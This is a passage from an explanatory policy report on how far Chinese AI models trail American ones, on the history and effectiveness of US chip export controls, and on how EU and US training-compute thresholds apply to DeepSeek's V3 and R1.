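The size of the lead also depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, about six months before V3. Amodei got 7 to 10 months by comparing when the two companies trained their models. Release dates understate the lead of a company that tests a finished model for longer before selling it. By scaling01's estimate, the more thorough safety testing at American laboratories could hide about a month of their lead. If so, a lead measured by release dates already excludes some of the time American companies used for safety testing.

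The American lead can be larger than released models show. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position of systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was uncertain. If so, the companies were also using some of their lead to be cautious, though perhaps not by choice.

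All the lags so far measure how long ago American companies had what China has now. Someone planning a pause needs to know how long China will take to reach what American companies have now, which can be very different. On 20 January 2025 the backward-looking gap was about four months. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and no Chinese model passed it in the following year. If o3 was as good when OpenAI announced it as when it went on sale in April, the forward-looking lead was at least ten months on the day Nvidia's shares fell.

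Nobody could have known that in January 2025, because the length of a lead can only be forecast until the follower catches up. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that the fastest Chinese laboratories would need 6.6 to 12.5 months from April to match Mythos Preview.

### The gap up to December 2026

The lead shrank again in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a gap of about 4.4 months from different data, based on how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete.

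| Period | Model or models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First Chinese model to pass GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7–10 months, by training dates | Amodei |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese models | More than 8 months | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
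| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 or 5 months, by index | scaling01 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The latest figure is for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka measures how far an open-weight model is behind by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China was about three months ahead of the United States among models that anyone can download.

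Three months is probably a low estimate of the American lead. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His index also comes from Artificial Analysis, whose main index gave V4 Pro about a quarter of the lag that CAISI found. Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the American models on that main index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 when it first became available in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

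A month of lead also covers more progress than it once did. Epoch AI has measured progress of 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At those rates, three months now bring as much progress as seven months did at the slower pace. A short lead is therefore more useful to a country that hopes to set terms for others, but not to a company that needs five months to repair its model, unless repairs have also become faster.

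## Export controls on AI chips

The US government tries to preserve the American lead mainly by deciding who may buy AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists which chips need an export licence and for which countries. For years it refused nearly all licences to send the most powerful chips to China, a policy known as a presumption of denial.

Export controls slow Chinese developers only if good AI needs many advanced chips and China can't get them another way or make its own. R1 made people doubt that the chips were needed. But the controls had let many advanced chips through before January 2025, which explains much of how DeepSeek got its hardware.

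### How the H800 and the H20 stayed legal

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They applied only to chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and one for interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Both matter when developers train a model on many chips at once. Government sources told CSIS that officials knew the rule would block Nvidia's A100, then its best chip, and the forthcoming H100. The officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because designing a new one to fit the rule would normally take years.

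Nvidia modified its existing chips to comply with the rules. Small manufacturing defects are common in advanced chips, so the company builds in spare components and tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. By blowing fuses on A100s, it cut their interconnect speed to below the threshold without reducing their processing power. It sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, its equivalent of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Both were legal because they exceeded only one of the two thresholds. CSIS cites reporting by the technology news site The Information that they performed so well that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling of the originals.

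*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, says the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month. Former officials told CSIS that the mistake was clear internally by December 2022. Yet the government did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips with little use in AI.

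The October 2023 update also applied to Chinese companies abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a seller needed a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Without this rule, a Chinese firm could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

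Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. RAND puts its computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, which kept it under the new limits. But those limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and the H20's bandwidth is high. A trained model repeatedly reads its weights and its record of the conversation from memory as it generates text, so a chip with fast memory can run a model well even if it calculates slowly. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running reasoning models. CSIS cites a report that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024.

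### Late repairs before R1

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers package with AI processors. The plan had leaked that summer. According to CSIS's industry sources, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had by then stockpiled enough of the memory for at least a year of production. The H20, which came with this memory installed, remained legal to export.

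The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. One, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). Its exceptions included one for small amounts of computing power and a general authorisation for trusted companies from allied countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). One purpose of the rule was to make smuggling through third countries harder.

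The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with chip factories. Huawei had used shell companies to order from TSMC despite American rules against it. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. RAND more cautiously puts the number at hundreds of thousands or more.

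Huawei's newer Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, and about 75% of the finished chips work, so 2 million dies would yield roughly 750,000 chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60% of an H100's performance for running models. On those figures, TSMC's deliveries gave China the inference capacity of about 450,000 H100s. If the officials' count is right, this was a far bigger failure of the controls than anything DeepSeek is accused of, but it got much less attention than R1.

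### Which chips DeepSeek had

The firmest evidence is for the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of V3's improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect. DeepSeek's engineers also bypassed CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming software, and wrote some instructions in a lower-level language to control the chips more closely. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s. The company therefore probably did use H800s for V3, but this evidence doesn't show what other chips were in its data centres.

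The table breaks down SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips that DeepSeek and its parent fund could use in January 2025.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 | Financial Times report that the fund had them by mid-2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 | None specific to DeepSeek |
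| H100 | 10,000 | Never | Chinese press claims that DeepSeek trained R1 on them |

Apart from the A100s, the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate add up to the 50,000 Hopper chips widely quoted during the crash. Even if the estimate is right, 80% of the Hopper chips were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China when they were new. Only the H100s would imply smuggling. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources for its H100 count, and Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the controls. DeepSeek's papers can't settle whether it used H100s because, as CSIS observes, admitting it would mean confessing to a breach of American law.

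Smuggling on the necessary scale did exist. CSIS found no public evidence of it before October 2023, when the H800 was still available, but by mid-2024 The Information had interviewed people from eight networks dealing in H100s. Each network produced evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. Smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines.

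Nvidia's Singapore revenue is a popular but weaker piece of evidence that chips reached China. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2% by shipping address, and some commentators inferred that the difference went to China. The figures show only that customers billed in Singapore had chips delivered elsewhere, which multinational companies often do for ordinary reasons.

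### What R1 seemed to show about the controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress in AI. DeepSeek's engineers had to learn to train models with less computing power, while American companies had an almost unlimited supply and little reason to economise. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. Brookings also named two older weaknesses in the controls, the black market and the ease of using a chip in another country over the internet.

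The narrow version of this argument is convincing. With better chips, DeepSeek could have put the effort it spent working around the H800's slow interconnect into something else. But American companies try to save computing power too. RAND estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over 12 years. Those 18 halvings amount to a reduction of about 262,000-fold. The first controls came ten years into that period. RAND adds that if scarcity produced better AI, start-ups with hardly any chips would lead the field.

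Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, evidently thought the shortage had left the company worse off, even if it had also taught the company useful things. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this six months before R1 was released, so he wasn't taking sides in the later argument. In another interview he said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, a handicap that CSIS attributes to using H800s instead of H100s.

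RAND and CSIS blamed gaps and delays in the controls. On their account, DeepSeek bought its A100s before there were any controls and its H800s before the government corrected the mistake of allowing them, so R1 shows what China could do with chips the rules had failed to stop. Liang's complaint fits this account well, since he made it nine months after the H800 ban. RAND argues that DeepSeek would have struggled to train V3 if the controls had worked from the start, because it would have had to use H20s.

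DeepSeek could probably have done V3's final training run on H20s, though it would have been harder and more expensive. Each H20 has 6.7 times less performance than the H800s DeepSeek used, so the run would have needed about 13,700 of them for the same 55 days, assuming that so many chips could work together without extra losses. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had 30,000. But the hundreds of experiments before the final run would have needed the same slow chips. Controls of this kind are therefore better at reducing the number of things a laboratory can try than at preventing any particular model.

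Amodei drew the opposite conclusion to Brookings from the same efficiency gains. He argued that if each chip does more, each chip is worth more, and so is an advantage in chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares this to Henry Ford making his cars go ten times as far on a tank of petrol, which would have made oil reserves more valuable. Spending after the crash supports the comparison. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend nearly 50% more on chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024.

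Amodei also thought people were judging the controls by the wrong standard. The powerful AI he wanted to keep from China would need millions of chips, and he did not believe the controls were designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. The trouble with this defence is that no model from a company of DeepSeek's size could have been evidence against it.

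Liang's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies. Amodei reasoned that 50,000 Hopper chips was within a factor of two or three of what those companies had, which counts an H20 as equal to an H100. By RAND's figure, 30,000 H20s have the computing power of about 4,500 H100s, so DeepSeek's whole Hopper fleet would have been worth around 24,500 H100s for training. The largest American cluster, at Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 by early 2025. If SemiAnalysis's numbers are right, Liang had good reason to feel short of chips.

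Chinese readers took a close interest in Amodei's essay. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* presented a rebuttal by a Chinese AI engineer, who argued that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025 by following known methods. He argued that AI is more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons, which can be kept from a country, and that supply chains and Chinese hardware would eventually get around any ban. He conceded that restrictions made advanced chips harder to get in the short term and might delay some breakthroughs.

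That concession matters more for safety than the rest of the rebuttal, because the controls were meant to gain time. CSIS, which supports them, also says they can at best slow China down. Somebody who believes that AI will eventually spread everywhere can still want that to take two more years. The engineer's condition was "enough money", which Liang said he already had.

### American policy after R1

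Supporters of the controls quickly cited R1 to argue for policy changes. Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted the H20 banned, and the foundation also wanted controls on remote access and better technology for BIS. Brookings wanted narrower controls and more investment at home. Over the next two years, the government did some of what each side had asked for, often within months of doing the opposite.

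In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This loosened the controls, but the government had published the rule a week before R1, and the technology industry had objected to it from the start. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the decision also left an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through their operations abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these purchases still needed licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

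A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified existing rules. But a legal requirement doesn't prevent sales if sellers think the government has dropped it. NTD reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such buyers in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to give up these chips, and "bona fide operators" could keep using theirs until further notice, according to the wording Holland & Knight (2026) quotes.

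Policy on the H20 was reversed faster. The Trump administration halted sales to China in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The April halt is the tightening that R1 most likely helped to bring about, because several analysts had demanded it in the two weeks after the crash. The order of events suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. If R1 did influence the decision, the effect lasted about three months.

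On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more capable member of the Hopper family than either the H800 or the H20. The government would take 25% in return, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits:

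- a total processing performance of 21,000, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS had started to count memory bandwidth, as critics of the H20 had wanted, but it set the limit high enough for the H200 to stay under it.

To get a licence, the seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. It can send at most one chip of a given model to China for every two it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

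Officials did not present any of this as a response to DeepSeek. Neither the rule, whose stated purpose is American technological leadership, nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) mentions the company. In the latter, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The change followed a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

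The January decision undid one of the stronger arguments for patience, which depended on the government leaving the threshold alone. The Foundation for American Innovation had expected the controls to become stricter without anyone changing them, because the threshold would stay at its 2023 level while the best chips kept improving.

On 16 November 2026, the government tightened the rules on renting chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay to use one in another country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule requires exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,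 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence.

Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation had both pointed to this gap in the last week of January 2025, almost 22 months before the government acted on it. The announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), cites the growth of cloud computing and again does not mention DeepSeek. A scandal at Nvidia was a more immediate prompt. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about his relationship with an associate from Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* says his departure had increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia.

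### Whether the controls worked less well

The Megaspeed case is relevant to Amodei's claim that nobody could easily hide $10 billion of trade. Johnson cites reports that the associate helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has shown publicly how many did. If a large share did, smugglers, or companies making purchases abroad that look legal, can operate on a much larger scale than Amodei thought in January 2025. House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

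Enforcement was thin before R1 and did not obviously improve afterwards. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee all American exports with possible military uses. On 5 February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for breaking export controls, one of many changes made in the same memorandum. BIS has since imposed some large penalties, including $252 million on the equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026 for illegal shipments to China worth about $126 million. Those shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, so the penalty came too late to stop them, though it may deter other companies.

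China's own chips had not made the controls irrelevant by early 2025. CSIS's sources said that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer in China, got only about 16 fully working dies from a wafer with room for 80. DeepSeek tested Huawei's hardware and reportedly found it unattractive for training, and it expected the software to need years of work. The controls on chipmaking equipment are part of the reason, since they denied SMIC the most advanced machines for printing circuits. DeepSeek has kept up a steady pace since then, and CAISI estimated that its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The controls could explain that lag, but so could several other factors.

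A better sign that the controls still mattered is that Chinese companies kept running out of computing power. CSIS thinks DeepSeek restricted sign-ups in January 2025 far more likely because it was short of chips than because of the cyberattacks it blamed. Moonshot AI paused subscriptions in 2026. Shortages alone don't show that the controls worked, because American companies run short too. OpenAI limited use of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it lacked chips. The Chinese shortages still suggest that the controls had an effect, mainly because Chinese companies ran short with far fewer users than OpenAI, which was serving 400 million people a week.

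The H200 is a more complicated case because the Chinese government also began to restrict it. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Even so, he told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

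Later that month Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. AsiaOne, reporting her announcement, said that Beijing had been limiting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

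The American rules on direct sales to China were therefore weaker in late 2026 than on the day DeepSeek released R1, while the rules on third countries were stricter on paper. As far as the official documents show, R1 caused neither change. Most H200s stayed out of mainland China because the Chinese government wanted to build up its own chip industry, a policy it can change without American approval. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's approval, 12 times the number of Hopper chips DeepSeek supposedly had when it released R1.

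## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Export controls try to keep computing power away from China. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds to decide which models deserve a regulator's attention. A law that imposes extra duties on dangerous models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone can use them. A model can't be tested before it exists, but its developer knows in advance roughly how much computation the training will take.

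For several years, training compute was also a fair guide to a model's capabilities. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as its developer adds computing power and data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this let regulators watch a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone, because only those companies could get the scarce chips needed for the biggest training runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical reason for using training compute: it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. In the same document, the Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

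### The two thresholds of January 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to give the government information about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that this threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, and that no known model had crossed it by the end of December 2024.

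The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high, which about 20 models appeared to have crossed by then. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to such things as public health or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must:

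- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it
- test the model, including with deliberate attacks
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

Developers of free open-source models can skip some of the Act's paperwork, but they lose that exemption once a model poses systemic risk.

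Neither threshold bound DeepSeek when it released R1. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, and the EU duties started only on 2 August 2025. R1's release could therefore test only the design of the thresholds, by showing which models they would have covered.

### R1's training compute

A common rule of thumb, which the Commission also uses, puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. The model performs a multiplication and an addition with each parameter when it makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. For V3, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

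6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, and the Commission offers it for models that use all their parameters for every token. For V3, the estimate should count only the parameters used for each token, because the Act counts the computation a developer actually performs. Entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model at six times the EU threshold.

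The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Its worked example for Nvidia's H100 assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use. With those values, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This check is crude because V3's 8-bit arithmetic has a higher peak speed and DeepSeek's chips ran at a lower share of it, but it also puts V3 well below the EU threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the first estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three for V3 to cross the threshold.

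R1's own training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's. If the chips ran at the same rate as in V3's training, this added a little under 2 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The definition of training matters more than these errors. Interconnects estimated that DeepSeek's preparatory experiments used two to four times as much compute as V3's final run. Including them would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. But the Commission does not count exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

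Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on as much text as V3 would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put Llama above the EU threshold and leave V3 below it, even though V3 got better results. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference in compute. Its 8-bit arithmetic made training cheaper but did not lower the FLOP count, because the Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

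### The Commission's response to DeepSeek

American officials never mentioned DeepSeek when they changed the chip rules, but the European Commission discussed it openly. In the spring of 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute", according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He added that the compute threshold should change with the technology and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks of what models can do.

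He also said that many models had probably crossed the threshold already. That was a reason to raise it, although DeepSeek was a reason to lower it. Pinsent Masons pointed out that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape on AI. No single number could have solved both problems, because the threshold covered models that were no longer exceptional but missed DeepSeek's exceptional, cheaper model.

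The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, either on the Commission's own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission considers whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users. R1 would have been a plausible candidate on several of these criteria. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek's.

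### Why other models could slip through

V3 stayed below the threshold because DeepSeek trained it efficiently. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises the concern that developers could also stay below it by moving computation from training to use. A reasoning model gives better answers when it can compute for longer, and that computation doesn't count as training.

Ord suggests a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other:

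effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using ten times more computation per answer improves a model's performance about as much as using five times more in pretraining, the initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation on each answer performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

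By the same rule, a model with V3's training would need about five times as much computation per answer to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. R1 can easily do that by writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning. Matching a model at the American threshold would take about 130 times as much. The 0.7 is a rough average from studies in which each tenfold increase in inference was worth between a threefold and a tenfold increase in pretraining, so the fivefold figure could be anywhere from threefold to ninefold.

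Extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a point where more of it stops helping. Ord expected these limits to recede quickly, because OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

Inference compute is hard to include in a legal threshold. A model's training compute either exceeds a threshold or doesn't, but its inference compute depends on what each user asks and how much they are willing to pay, so the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. That would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide what counts as such training, and he concedes that the law would be more complicated and less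 clear-cut.

Caputo starts from reports that the leading companies were getting disappointing results from ever larger pretraining runs, possibly because good text was running out. If larger runs stop improving models, the leaders can no longer extend their lead by spending more on pretraining, and other companies will catch up. He calls the level they would all reach the "pretraining frontier". Beyond it, progress would come from better methods, which are much harder for officials to observe than large clusters of chips. Officials would have more companies to watch, and training compute, their best indicator of which ones to focus on, would become less informative.

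He presents this as one possible future. His paper also describes another, in which companies find something new to scale, such as inference or synthetic data, and large computing budgets matter as much as before. The growth in spending on chips after R1 supports the second possibility. That would help a regulator who can identify the companies spending the most, but it wouldn't fix a threshold that counts the wrong part of their spending.

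Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques that a developer could use to stay under a threshold without giving up capability, and they proposed a correction for each.

| Technique | How it works | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train an existing model further | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Use an old model to help train a new one | Assume that it saves up to 10 times the compute |
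| Model expansion | Enlarge a trained model and continue | Assume that it saves 20–76% of the compute |
| Extra inference | Spend more calculation on each answer | Assume that 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times as much training |

They chose 15% to separate real retraining from the minor adjustments that thousands of people make to public models. Under one of the scaling laws, a model needs 14.4% more training compute to reduce its prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they considered statistically reliable.

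A regulator following this rule would have ignored the stage that made R1 a reasoning model, because R1-Zero's trial-and-error training took only about 3.6% as many GPU-hours as V3's, below the 15% cutoff. The scaling law describes how well a model predicts text, but this training improved R1's reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos mention that small amounts of fine-tuning sometimes have large effects, but they treat these cases as exceptions.

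### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds have a good reply to much of this, which is that a threshold only has to produce a short list of models for closer examination, not measure danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes broad agreement in the research that thresholds are useful for this first screening but inadequate as a whole system of regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos also want to keep thresholds, despite the gaps they found.

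The AI Act deals better with harmless models above the compute threshold than with dangerous models below it. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission won't exempt the model because of its safety measures. Developers have no duty to tell anyone about a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and start the designation procedure.

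Caputo doubts that this will happen often. He expects the threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption suggests, because a small office can use it to choose which of many models to examine. R1 was an easy case because no regulator could have overlooked the most downloaded app in America. An equally capable model with few users would be a better test of the designation power.

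People also disagree about what the filter is for. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A model that counted as posing systemic risk in 2025 might not in 2028. This makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the newest models, but a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack keeps that ability when a better model comes out.

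Falling compute requirements make this worse for any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, as RAND estimated, a capability that first requires 10^25 FLOP can be reached about 13 months later with the amount of compute used to train V3. V3 was unusual in January 2025, but on this trend every capability that the EU threshold catches will eventually be available below it. Lawmakers set the threshold high to avoid covering small developers, and lowering it to keep up would bring in more and more of them.

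### What the EU did next

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, a few months after Regnier's statement. They left the threshold at 10^25, and in September 2026 Ansari still listed that figure as in force. The guidelines focus on what developers must count. Developers have to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission if it will exceed the threshold. If it won't, they have to keep checking for as long as the model exists.

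The total includes fine-tuning by the developer, so one of the gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos worried about does not exist in Europe. It also includes compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. If a company has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used for all 100. This partly answers Ord, because it covers inference used to build a model but not inference after release.

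The rules for distillation are much looser. A developer that trains a small model on a large one's outputs doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large model or to generate publicly accessible training data. A company could therefore download a public collection of R1's answers, train its own model on them and count only the compute for its own training. Pistillo and Villalobos had instead recommended raising the count by up to tenfold for models that learned from other models.

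In the EU, companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt public models. But R1's training used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's, so an outside company that turned V3 into R1 would have fallen far below that threshold.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The European threshold therefore has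 more legal force than it did when DeepSeek released R1, but it has the same blind spot. DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance, as do developers of other models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

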